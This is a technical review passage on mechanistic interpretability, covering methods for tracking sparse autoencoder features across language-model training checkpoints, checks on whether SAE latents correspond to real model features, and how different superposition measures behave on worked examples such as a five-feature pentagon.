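*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* introduced a method called SAE-Track in 2024. It trains the first SAE from random weights and initializes each later one with the previous SAE's weights. Each latent keeps its index throughout, so no matching is necessary.

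In one example on Pythia-410M, the first SAE trained on 300 million tokens, the next four on 5 million each, and the rest on 15 million each. That comes to about 1.1 billion tokens over nearly 60 checkpoints, whereas training every SAE in full would take about 17 billion.

SAE-Track relies on activations changing little between checkpoints. The paper supports this with a theorem that one training step moves each activation vector by less than a chosen ε if gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough. But most public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the theorem only guarantees that each vector moves by less than 1,000ε between them. The method can also fail when activations change abruptly. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, almost all activation vectors pointed the same way, and tracking became unstable around then.

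The researchers describe three phases. During initialisation and warm-up, some latents respond to a particular token, while others are mostly noise. In the emergent phase, latents for broader concepts begin to form. In the convergent phase, both the token latents and the concept latents stabilise.

They also measured how far each feature had formed, using a method that doesn't rely on the chain of SAEs. They took the 25 tokens in context that most activated a latent at the final checkpoint. At every earlier checkpoint, they calculated the average cosine between the model's activation vectors for those examples and subtracted the average cosine between random examples. The score was high from the start for most single-token features and rose gradually for concepts. It is likely to be highest at the end of training because the examples were chosen to belong together there. The gradual rise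 is still informative, since the choice of examples alone would not explain why concepts and single tokens follow different curves.

Decoder directions kept drifting after the latents' meanings had stabilized, and most settled only late in training. SAE-Track is biased against finding this drift, because each SAE starts from the previous checkpoint's directions and trains only briefly. Stecher and colleagues used a method with the opposite bias and also found that activation patterns settled before directions, so neither method's bias probably produced the result.

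A latent can keep the same index across checkpoints while the feature it represents changes. In the researchers' sample of 256 latents, some switched from representing one token to another, or came to represent a concept. Counting surviving indices would treat each of these latents as one long-lived feature, even though one feature had replaced another.

As a check, the researchers ran the procedure backwards, starting from an SAE for the final checkpoint. The overall pattern was the same, so it was not caused by early features using up the dictionary. But the backward run also initialises each SAE with its neighbour's weights, so it favours continuity just as much. Training a few SAEs from random weights and comparing their latents one by one with those in the chain would test for that bias.

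### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns the latents for all checkpoints together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method to follow features across layers. For checkpoints, let h(t) be the activation vector that checkpoint t produces for a given token. The crosscoder computes

z = ReLU(Σ_t W_enc(t) h(t) + b),

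ĥ(t) = z₁u₁(t) + … + z_n u_n(t) + c(t),

where b and c(t) are learned biases. Each latent has one value z_i per token, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate decoder vector u_i(t) for each checkpoint. Training minimises

Σ_t ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i z_i ‖u_i(t)‖.

The length of u_i(t), called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint t. If the latent does not help reconstruct h(t), a non-zero norm only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it. The penalty sums the norms across checkpoints. If it instead used the length of all the decoder vectors joined together, a small norm at one checkpoint would add almost nothing to the penalty when the norms at other checkpoints were large, so features confined to a few checkpoints would be harder to identify.

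This definition allows a feature's direction to change completely, as long as the feature stays active on the same tokens. The drawback is the crosscoder's size. The largest one that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M had 98,304 latents and a separate encoder and decoder for each of 32 checkpoints. That comes to about 4.8 billion parameters, 30 times as many as the model has.

They trained on 800 million tokens and rescaled the activations so that every checkpoint had the same average length. They also replaced the ReLU with a threshold on z_i‖u_i(t)‖, so a latent can be active at one checkpoint and inactive at another on the same token. In their version, absent latents keep a small positive norm, so they counted a latent as present only when its norm exceeded 0.3.

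To test whether a latent's decoder norm reflects the feature's presence at a checkpoint, they trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when the latent was active. The probes' error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so features with larger norms tended to be easier to read from the activations.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. The initial features dipped around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Directions changed sharply around step 1,000 and rotated more slowly afterward, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the change. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while most latents that help continue a repeated sequence appeared between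 steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The two histories also appeared in two other training runs of Pythia-160M, with different text and with half as many checkpoints. They appeared in a GPT-2 model too, but the norms of its initial features did not peak at step 0. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position, and these vectors were initially long enough to dominate the activations, so rescaling the total length made the other features look weak. An early rise in decoder norm can therefore mean that some other part of the activations has shrunk.

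The shared values can also make a feature seem to exist before the model has learned it. Suppose a model learns to represent "this text is French" at step 5,000. The later checkpoints determine when the crosscoder's French latent is active. At step 100 the model represents only individual tokens, but French passages contain many French tokens, so their average activation vector already differs from that of other text. The latent can reduce the reconstruction error at step 100 by pointing along that difference. Its norm at that step would then be above zero, although the model had no French feature yet.

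Crosscoders can also split one feature into several latents that cover different stretches of training. Ge and colleagues found three such latents for long repeated passages. They then searched for latents whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of the three. From step 2,000 on, almost exactly one of these latents was present at each checkpoint, but the total number across training increased with dictionary size. A larger dictionary can thus shorten lifetimes and add births without changing the number of features at any checkpoint. They found this splitting mainly among features that were active on many tokens. When one latent disappears as another appears, comparing their directions helps show whether they are the same feature.

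*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reduced the compute needed by covering only two or three checkpoints at a time. For a model with about a billion parameters, training the crosscoder took roughly 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. More latents stayed dead when the checkpoints were further apart in training.

They also estimated how much removing each latent at each checkpoint would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, then divided the size of that effect by the total over all checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, a latent for the token "man" had 52% of its total effect at the 1-billion-token checkpoint, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at the end of training. Most such gaps involved latents that were harder to interpret. A feature's role in a task can evidently disappear and return, so its effect is worth plotting alongside its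 decoder norm.

### One dictionary for all checkpoints

The way to follow features that takes the least compute is to train an SAE on the final checkpoint and apply it to all the others. This assumes that feature directions stay fixed, which the results above contradict, especially for the period before step 1,000. He et al. tested this method on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M. The SAE reconstructed the final checkpoint well but failed on early ones. With this method, a feature that has only changed direction seems to be absent.

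Their own dictionary spans 32 checkpoints and works like a crosscoder, but it uses weights instead of activations. Each token has one value per latent, and each latent has a separate direction at every checkpoint.

With 8,192 latents, the spanning dictionary explained 78% of the variance and used about 204 latents per row. Separate SAEs of the same width explained 73% to 82% but used 925 to 1,150 latents per row. Ge and colleagues found that crosscoders and separate SAEs used similar numbers of latents on activations, so the large difference here may be specific to unembedding rows or to the training settings.

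Individual histories depended heavily on those settings. He and colleagues classified each latent by when its decoder norm was large. The next table gives results for Pythia-160M:

| Latents | Penalty λ | Early, then fading | Present throughout | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.3 | 46% | under 1% | 53% |
| 24,576 | 0.3 | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| 8,192 | 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 8,192 | 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

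The last two fits also included a loss term for dead latents. Different seeds gave nearly the same percentages, so agreement between seeds does not show that a history is independent of the settings.

The choice of checkpoints mattered just as much. In Pythia-1B, 24% of latents were strong early and then faded. When He and colleagues fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, that share fell to 0.02%. Removing the early checkpoints from the original dictionary's curves without refitting it left the share at 25%. The early checkpoints had therefore changed which latents the dictionary learned, including how it described later checkpoints.

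The timing of the overall change was much more stable. Of 21 dictionaries for three Pythia models, 20 placed the change in the period already reported, from step 512 to about 1,600, and the other placed it in the next candidate period. Claims about when many features change together are therefore safer than claims about the proportion that persist.

With a shared dictionary, a bad checkpoint file also affects the results for other checkpoints. The Pythia-1B fit included the defective file for step 116,000, and explained variance dipped at that step. Because each token's values combine all the checkpoints, the wrong weights influence the latents used to describe the other checkpoints.

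### How each procedure records a change

The procedures would be expected to record the same event differently:

| Change in the network | Matched separate SAEs | SAE started from the previous one | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Some false births and deaths | Little change | No change |
| A feature's direction turns sharply | One continuing latent | Tracking may fail | One continuing latent |
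| One feature fades and an unrelated one forms | A death and a birth | One index may cover both | Two latents |
| One feature splits into five | A death and five births | The old latent may keep one part | Five latents may be present from the start |

The last entry matters for measuring overlap. Suppose a network has one feature for French text at an early checkpoint and later has five, for types of French text such as news, law and recipes. A crosscoder can use five latents at every checkpoint. Early on, all five would point in the single French direction, and if their vectors were equally long, each would have a feature dimensionality of 1/5. If the five features later became perpendicular, each value would rise to 1. Superposition would appear to have disappeared, although the network had only gone from one feature with its own dimension to five features with one dimension each. Merging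 nearly parallel latents separately at each checkpoint reduces this error.

### Overlap and D_i from checkpoint-specific directions

The cosines at a checkpoint are calculated from the decoder vectors u_i(t) of all latents present there, as with any other set of directions. D_i takes more care to calculate because it also depends on the vectors' lengths.

A crosscoder does not fix those lengths. Multiplying a latent's values by any positive number and dividing all its decoder vectors by the same number changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty. He and colleagues therefore treat the shape of a decoder norm's curve as meaningful but not its height. D_i compares lengths between latents, so it depends on this arbitrary choice of scale. For example, two vectors of length one with a cosine of 0.5 each have D = 0.8. Dividing the second latent's values by three and tripling its vector's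 length changes D to 0.31 for the first latent and 0.97 for the second, although the reconstruction stays the same.

The following procedure avoids the problem:

1. Keep latents whose decoder norm at checkpoint t is above a fixed share of its own maximum, and merge nearly parallel ones.
2. Calculate s_i, the root mean square of z_i on the tokens where latent i is active, and set W_i = s_i u_i(t). Use the same s_i at every checkpoint.
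3. Add up the matrices W_jW_jᵀ for all the latents to get M, which has m rows and m columns. Then D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / (W_iᵀMW_i).
4. Repeat the calculation with random directions, keeping the length of every vector.

The formula in step 3 gives the same result as comparing every pair of latents, but avoids nearly 10 billion comparisons for a dictionary of 98,304 latents. With separate SAEs, or a chain of them, we have to measure s_i at each checkpoint because the latent values are not shared.

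Ge and colleagues calculated D_i from the raw decoder vectors and added up the values at each checkpoint. The total fell and then rose around the turning point near step 1,000. In Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the layer's 768 dimensions. The share was lower in Pythia-6.9B, which they attribute to its smaller dictionary.

They interpret the curve as evidence for two learning phases. Early in training, the model's predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the loss approached the lowest value possible with those statistics alone. They propose that the model then compresses the features present at initialisation to make room for new ones, which form in superposition.

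The token statistics are good evidence for an early phase of simple learning, but the total of D_i is weaker evidence for superposition. With 98,304 random vectors of equal length in 768 dimensions, the total would be 99% of the width, and about 1,800 would be enough to reach 70%. The total can rise because more latents have long decoder vectors, even if their directions are random. It can fall when the vectors occupy fewer dimensions, so the early dip may reflect the collapse in effective rank that other studies found at that stage. The random baseline in step 4 would help distinguish these explanations.

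Tracked latents allow a more direct test of whether new features crowd old ones. The reciprocal of D_i is a sum with one term for each latent:

1/D_i = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j)² / ‖W_i‖⁴.

Some of the terms come from latents already present at the previous checkpoint, and the rest come from new ones. Suppose D_i falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so 1/D_i rises from 2 to 2.5. If new latents contribute 0.7 and the old latents' contribution falls by 0.2, the old features overlap less with feature i than before, but new features now overlap with it too. If the new latents contribute nothing, either the existing features overlap more with feature i than before, or its vector has become shorter relative to theirs.

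## Checking whether a sparse autoencoder found features of the model

Splitting 1/D_i into contributions from old and new latents is informative only if the latents correspond to features that the network represents. The same is true of F, ψ and every other estimate based on an SAE. Experiments on fully trained models have found several ways this correspondence can fail, and some of them would distort the estimates for early and late checkpoints by different amounts.

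### Untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that latents from random networks can be nearly as easy to explain as latents from trained ones. The paper compares SAEs for trained Pythia models of several sizes with SAEs for the same models at step 0 and for copies with random weights. To score a latent, a language model read an explanation of it and judged whether marked tokens had activated it. Scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, while the trained network had a clearer lead in Pythia-70M. A control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred scored near chance.

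The control suggests that the latents at step 0 come from the text and the random embeddings, not from learning. At step 0, every token has a random direction, and each position contains only one token, so the tokens are sparse features that greatly outnumber the dimensions. Multiplying the activations by a random matrix A changes each direction W_i to AW_i but leaves the feature values unchanged, so an SAE can still find the features in later layers. A count above zero at step 0 is therefore not necessarily an error.

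The paper does report one difference between trained and random networks, in how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, as measured by entropy. In trained networks this entropy rose with depth, while in random networks most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Plotting entropy beside the latent count would show whether latents for concepts had replaced latents for single tokens while the total stayed the same.

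In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found a sharper distinction between trained and randomly initialised models by training SAEs from different random seeds and checking which latents reappeared. For a trained GPT-2, about half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run. For a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share was far lower, although the latents' explanations could still score well.

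### Directions that stay close to random

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well an SAE can do if it barely learns its directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 latents active per token, and compared them with three restricted versions. In the table, explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs. Probing tests whether a single latent can identify a labelled concept, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject without altering others.

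| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept within a cosine of 0.8 of their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best restricted version for each measure, but no single version came close to full training on all three. In 30 comparisons across two language models and several layers and SAE types, full training had a statistically significant lead on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20.

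A minimum cosine of 0.8 also leaves considerable room for learning. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions at this width typically have a cosine of 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum to 0.95, the largest possible cosine with a perpendicular direction was 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own directions.

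This check matters most when overlap is measured with briefly trained SAEs. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, most decoder vectors were still close to their random starting directions after 5% of training, even though explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. If SAE training stopped that early at every checkpoint, the measured overlap would stay near the value for random directions however the network changed. Recording each decoder vector's cosine with its starting direction would show whether the vectors had moved.

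Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE's latents have settled. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in it. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. The SAEs for all checkpoints therefore need to be trained on the same number of tokens, and that number has to be large enough for the latents to settle.

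Korznikov and colleagues also used artificial activations with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of their directions. A BatchTopK SAE, which picks the largest latents across a whole batch instead of for each token, found only three but still explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK found 43% and the other three SAE types found 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features. If a network mainly adds rare features late in training, the number of features an SAE finds could therefore stay flat.

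### Different seeds, different latents

If decoder vectors stay near their starting directions, SAEs with different starting directions should learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs from different starting directions on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same latent in the other SAE, with cosines of at least 0.7. Of the 32,768 latents, 42% were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in just one. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

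Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and matched latents across runs by their decoder vectors alone. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing a set of stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers chose that ratio to compensate for the unstable latents' lower activity.

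Together, the unstable latents occupied a similar subspace in every run, so they weren't simply noise. That subspace had fewer effective dimensions than the stable latents' subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features unrestricted directions and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs found nearly all of the 80 in every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) similarly predicts that initialisation and regularisation should strongly affect whether runs agree on single directions within such subspaces, but have less effect on whether they agree on the subspaces.

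Two SAEs trained with different seeds can find different latents but similar numbers of them, so seed dependence undermines a total less than a claim about particular latents. Counting only stable latents would make the total more trustworthy, but it could exclude the most tightly packed features. In the artificial example, the 20 features that SAEs did not consistently identify were packed into a plane, at ten per dimension. If a network moved more features into such a plane during training, it would appear to lose features under this count.

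When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%. With an ℓ1 penalty, the unstable share was below 1%, but at similar sparsity the ℓ1 SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

Using the same seed at every checkpoint creates the opposite error. Two SAEs that start with identical vectors can end up with similar ones even if the activations have little in common. Paulo and Belrose suspect this affected an earlier study that matched latents between layers, because all its SAEs started from one seed. Anyone matching latents by direction across checkpoints should therefore give each SAE a different seed.

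### Splitting and absorption

Besides splitting features, SAEs can absorb them, which means that a general latent stays inactive because a more specific one is active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a "math" latent that is inactive when an "algebra" latent is active.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a network represents "maths" and "algebra" along perpendicular directions P and C of length one, and every passage about algebra activates both, giving an activation vector of P + C. An SAE with one latent for each direction incurs an ℓ1 penalty of 2λ on such a passage. If the algebra latent points along P + C instead, it can reconstruct the passage alone, with a value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. The maths latent then stays inactive on algebra and activates only on other mathematics. TopK creates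 a similar incentive because absorption frees one of the k active latents to represent something else.

The absorbed pair has a cosine of 0.71, although the network's own directions are perpendicular. If both decoder vectors have length one, each has a D of 0.67 instead of 1. If maths is active on 10% of tokens and algebra on 2%, always with a value of 1, F rises from 1.57 with correct latents to 1.78 with the absorbed pair. The SAE would therefore indicate more features and more superposition than the network has.

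Absorption can also lower the number of live latents. Suppose every mathematical passage is about algebra, geometry or calculus, and the network has four perpendicular directions, one for each branch and one for maths in general. An SAE can absorb the general direction into the three branch latents, so that the general latent never activates. The SAE then has three live latents for four features, and each pair of those latents has a cosine similarity of 0.5.

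Feature splitting and absorption probably both increase during training, because latents for broad concepts tend to form after latents for single tokens. As the number of general features grows, an SAE has more of them to split or absorb. A late rise in overlap could come partly from this growing hierarchy of general and specific features. The studies that measured these errors used finished models, so the size of the effect over training is unknown.

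Tian and colleagues estimated how often latents miss inputs that should activate them. They gave a language model passages that activated a latent, asked it to write similar ones, and tested whether the new passages also activated the latent. In an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, 82 of 1,347 easily explained latents, or 6%, activated on at most half of the new passages. Human judges rated 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from real activating text, close to the 83% for real examples. Wider SAEs missed more on average. Absorption is only one possible reason for a miss, and the test excluded rare latents.

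A linear probe can help identify absorption. If a probe for maths detects the concept in algebra passages where the maths latent is inactive, the network still represents the concept and the SAE has missed it. Repeating this for the same few concepts at an early, middle and late checkpoint would show whether this error becomes more common.

### Unequal reconstruction error

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and the unexplained part may contain features. The size of that part can vary between checkpoints even when the SAE settings are fixed, as it did when He and colleagues trained separate SAEs on checkpoints of Pythia-160M.

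Feature counts are not comparable between SAEs with different reconstruction errors. Suppose a layer holds 1,000 perpendicular features with equal variance and equal total activation. An SAE that reconstructs 900 of them perfectly and omits the rest explains 90% of the variance and gives F = 900. If the SAE for a later checkpoint explains only 80%, F falls to 800, although the layer still holds 1,000 features.

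One way to correct for unequal reconstruction error is to train several SAEs at each checkpoint, with different values of k or λ, and compare the counts at equal explained variance. But changing k can also affect how stable the latents are. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, raising k from 32 to 80 increased explained variance from 0.86 to 0.90 and the share of unstable latents from 5% to 12%. The count at fixed k is therefore worth plotting too. If both counts move in the same direction across checkpoints, unequal error is unlikely to explain the change.

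Explained variance can be misleading when massive activations put most of the variance along one direction. As that direction's share grows during training, an SAE that reconstructed nothing else would seem to improve. The match should therefore use explained variance computed after removing this direction. A common alternative is to insert the reconstruction into the model and measure how much the loss rises, but this doesn't work at step 0 because the model's predictions are poor even with the original activations.

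Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an SAE recovered more features. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Reconstruction error was about 34 times lower with k = 13 than with k = 4. But the k = 4 SAEs had a latent matching every feature with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9, while the k = 13 SAEs had one for only 11% of the features.

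### Latents that never become active

Bal then tested whether the latents respond to the features they match by presenting each feature alone 500 times and recording how often the latent with the closest decoder direction was active. In the k = 13 SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents were never active.

The paper's abstract describes this 77% as a share of features that had passed the recovery threshold, which is incorrect. Only one of the 17 pairs had a cosine above 0.9. For the other 16, the SAE had no sufficiently close latent to begin with. The results of a second run, with stricter control of numerical precision, are more informative:

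| SAE | Features with a match above 0.9 | Matched latents never active |
|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| k = 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 |

Bal attributes the difference between the runs to the new numerical settings, which caused training to produce different weights. But the share of features matched at k = 13 rose from about 11% to 82%, far more than it had varied among the three original seeds, so something else may have changed as well. Both runs used very small networks, and the second had only one SAE of each kind.

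All five inactive matches in the second run involved antipodal pairs. In one case, features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998, and the same latent was the closest match for both. It was active every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was present, because the latent pointed along feature 1 and the SAE's latent values cannot be negative.

Bal concludes that the SAE learned one latent for each shared axis. However, a latent that is inactive whenever feature 8 is present cannot help reconstruct that feature, so the SAE must either use other latents for it or fail to reconstruct it. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when matching latents to features, and so could have missed a suitable latent pointing the other way. Matching on signed cosines would show whether there is one. Signed matching is also important for checkpoint studies. Without it, the number of latents reported as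 inactive could keep rising simply because the network was forming antipodal pairs.

Bal also removed each matched latent and measured the effect on the network's output. For the k = 4 SAE, the output for the target feature typically changed about 134 times as much as the average for the other features. Removing the latent had no effect on feature 8, the second feature of an antipodal pair. But when Bal forced the latent on and reversed its sign, the output for feature 8 changed 310 times as much as the average for the others. A latent's direction can therefore be used to change a feature even if the latent's activity doesn't indicate when the feature is present.

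Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts from a few prompts each and compared them with the latents of a public SAE for GPT-2. Seven of the directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with a latent. In one of those seven cases, the latent was never active when the concept was present, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

### Evidence that latents can be real features

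Some of the favourable evidence concerns dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and contribute most to F. Many SAEs contain them, and researchers had suspected that they were artefacts of SAE training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real properties of the model, including a token's position and the entropy of the model's prediction. Excluding dense latents from a count could therefore remove real features.

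SAEs can also extract considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, as in the work on chess transformers that *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* cites. Language may make the comparison harder because words are already sparse and meaningful before a network processes them.

Full training also improves on simple baselines when a probe uses several latents. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, a five-latent probe scored 0.90 with Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.83 with the best restricted version. Individual latents are less reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the most informative latent for each of many classification tasks. Some fitted their task well, such as a latent for references to women in a task about the sex of historical figures, but others seemed unrelated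 to theirs.

### Checks to run at each checkpoint

1. Match reconstruction. Normalise the activations, set aside any dominant direction, and train SAEs with at least three values of k. Report the count at a fixed explained variance and at a fixed k.
2. Use at least three SAE seeds, with the same token budget at every checkpoint. Report the spread of the count and the share of latents that reappear. At one or two checkpoints, train for ten times as long to see whether either figure changes.
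3. Measure untrained networks. Besides step 0, use a copy of each later checkpoint with random weights that keep the mean and variance of each original weight matrix. If the count for these copies follows the same curve as the real count, changes in weight size may explain the curve.
4. Build synthetic layers with known superposition. Use the same width as the real layer, give the features widely varying frequencies, and match the average number active per token and the spread of variance over dimensions. Make versions with one, two, four and eight features per dimension, then train SAEs on them with the settings used for the model. If the count cannot separate four features per dimension from eight, it cannot support a claim that superposition doubled in that range.
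5. Remove latents and measure the effect on the model's loss. Do this for random groups of latents with similar total activation, and compare the result with removing equally long random vectors. For concepts with labelled text, also check that the matching latent is active when the concept is present, using signed cosines. The loss test is uninformative at step 0, so begin it at the first checkpoint where the model predicts clearly better than chance.

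## Comparing the measures and judging a change between checkpoints

Two measures can move in opposite directions between the same checkpoints, even if both are calculated correctly, because they depend on different properties of the layer. The regular pentagon is an example small enough to work through by hand.

### One pentagon under several measures

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores five features along unit vectors spaced 72° apart. Each feature is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The features are independent, and each is active on a small share p of inputs, so its variance is almost p. Suppose also that an ideal SAE has one latent per feature, each matching its feature's direction and value.

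When all five features are equally frequent, each has a D of 0.4. The activations have the same variance, 2.5p, in every direction of the plane, so the effective rank is 2. The features have equal shares of activation, so F = 5 and ψ = 2.5.

Now let feature 1 become nine times as frequent while every direction stays fixed. The extra variance of 8p lies entirely along W₁, so the eigenvalues become 10.5p and 2.5p. Their shares are 0.808 and 0.192, which gives

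R = exp(0.173 + 0.317) = 1.63.

Feature 1 now accounts for 9/13 of all activation and each of the others for 1/13, so

F = exp(0.255 + 4 × 0.197) = 2.84 and ψ = 1.42.

D and the cosines stay the same because their formulas don't include frequency. Anyone relying on ψ would conclude that superposition had fallen by over 40%, although no direction moved. Dividing F by the effective rank doesn't solve the problem, since that ratio also falls, from 2.5 to 1.74.

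A recovery test shows whether the layer still holds five readable features. When a feature is active alone, the decoder ReLU(1.45 W_i·h − 0.45) recovers it exactly, so errors arise only when more than one is active. If each feature was originally active on one input in 1,000, the lowest R² falls from 0.997 to 0.989, and the packing degree stays at 2.5 with a tolerance of 0.1. If each was originally active on one input in 50, the lowest R² falls from 0.95 to 0.79, and the decoder no longer recovers all five. F drops from 5 to 2.84 in both cases.

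Shi and colleagues also define the superposition benefit, which is how much lower the reconstruction error is than with the best perpendicular arrangement of the same width. Here, that arrangement stores two features and drops three. If each feature initially appears in one input in 1,000, the pentagon's error with the decoder above is 99.6% lower than the perpendicular arrangement's before the change and 98% lower after it, so superposition remains almost as useful.

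The change would look different with a linear probe. The best linear decoder initially has an R² of 0.40 on every feature. Afterwards, its R² is 0.86 on feature 1, 0.37 on feature 1's two neighbours and 0.20 on the other two. These four features have become harder to read linearly because feature 1, which is frequent, now interferes with them more often.

For contrast, keep the frequencies equal and squeeze the five directions into a fan, with 18° between neighbours:

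| Measure | Pentagon | One feature nine times as frequent | Directions squeezed into a fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Mean squared cosine | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.64 |
| Effective rank | 2 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
| F | 5 | 2.84 | 5 |
| ψ | 2.5 | 1.42 | 2.5 |

Effective rank falls by nearly the same amount in both cases, but the features crowd together only in the fan. F stays at 5 in the fan, although reading isolated features exactly now requires a multiplier of about 20 instead of 1.45. The larger multiplier also magnifies the interference whenever two features are active.

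In a checkpoint study with fixed text, a property such as "this text is French" occurs equally often at every checkpoint, but the network may learn to represent it in more contexts or more strongly. If feature 1 became three times as strong instead of nine times as frequent, its variance would again grow ninefold and the effective rank would again be 1.63, but F would be 4.37. D would stay at 0.4 if we counted the added strength as part of the feature's value. If we counted it as part of the direction's length, D would change to 0.86 for feature 1, 0.31 for its neighbours and 0.13 for the other two.

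Training may well produce this kind of change. In the linear classifier that Li and colleagues analysed, gradient descent enlarges each singular value of the representation in proportion to its current size, so a direction that common classes have already made large grows fastest.

### The measures side by side

The measures differ in what the experimenter has to know beforehand, and few of them start at zero in an untrained network:

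| Measure | What must be known | Range | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature dimensionality, D_i | All feature directions and their lengths | 0 to 1, with a sum of at most m | About m/(m + d − 1) |
| Mean squared cosine | A set of directions | (d − m)/(m(d − 1)) to 1 when d exceeds m | About 1/m |
| Effective rank | Activations | 1 to m | Depends on the scale of the weights |
| Neuron scores | Labels or top examples | Depends on the score | Undefined for some silent neurons |
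| Live latents | A trained SAE | 0 to dictionary size n | 3,327 across four layers of Pythia-160M |
| F and ψ | A trained SAE | F from 1 to n, ψ from 1/m to n/m | Must be measured at step 0 |
| Packing degree | Feature values, a decoder class and a tolerance | 0 to d/m | Can exceed 0 with random directions |

Explanation scores don't start near zero either, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* showed.

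The next table lists what each measure leaves out, what can change it apart from superposition, and when a comparison is fair:

| Measure | Ignores | Also changes with | Between checkpoints | Between layers or models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D_i | Signs, biases, recovery | Missing features, arbitrary vector lengths | Yes, if lengths share one scale | Beside a random baseline |
| Mean squared cosine | Frequency, reading directions | Shared components, duplicate latents | Yes, raw and centred | Beside a random baseline |
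| Effective rank | Number of features | Frequency, massive activations | Yes, with the same tokens | Only as a count of dimensions in use |
| Neuron scores | Angles among features | Rotation, learning rate, silent neurons | Yes, with the same labels | Weak evidence |
| Live latents | Strength, angles | SAE settings, threshold | Yes, after correcting for scale | Rarely |
| F and ψ | Angles, recovery | Frequency, strength, splitting | Yes, at equal reconstruction | Only at equal reconstruction |
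| Packing degree | Whether the network uses the features | Text, decoder, tolerance | Yes | Yes, with the same features and text |

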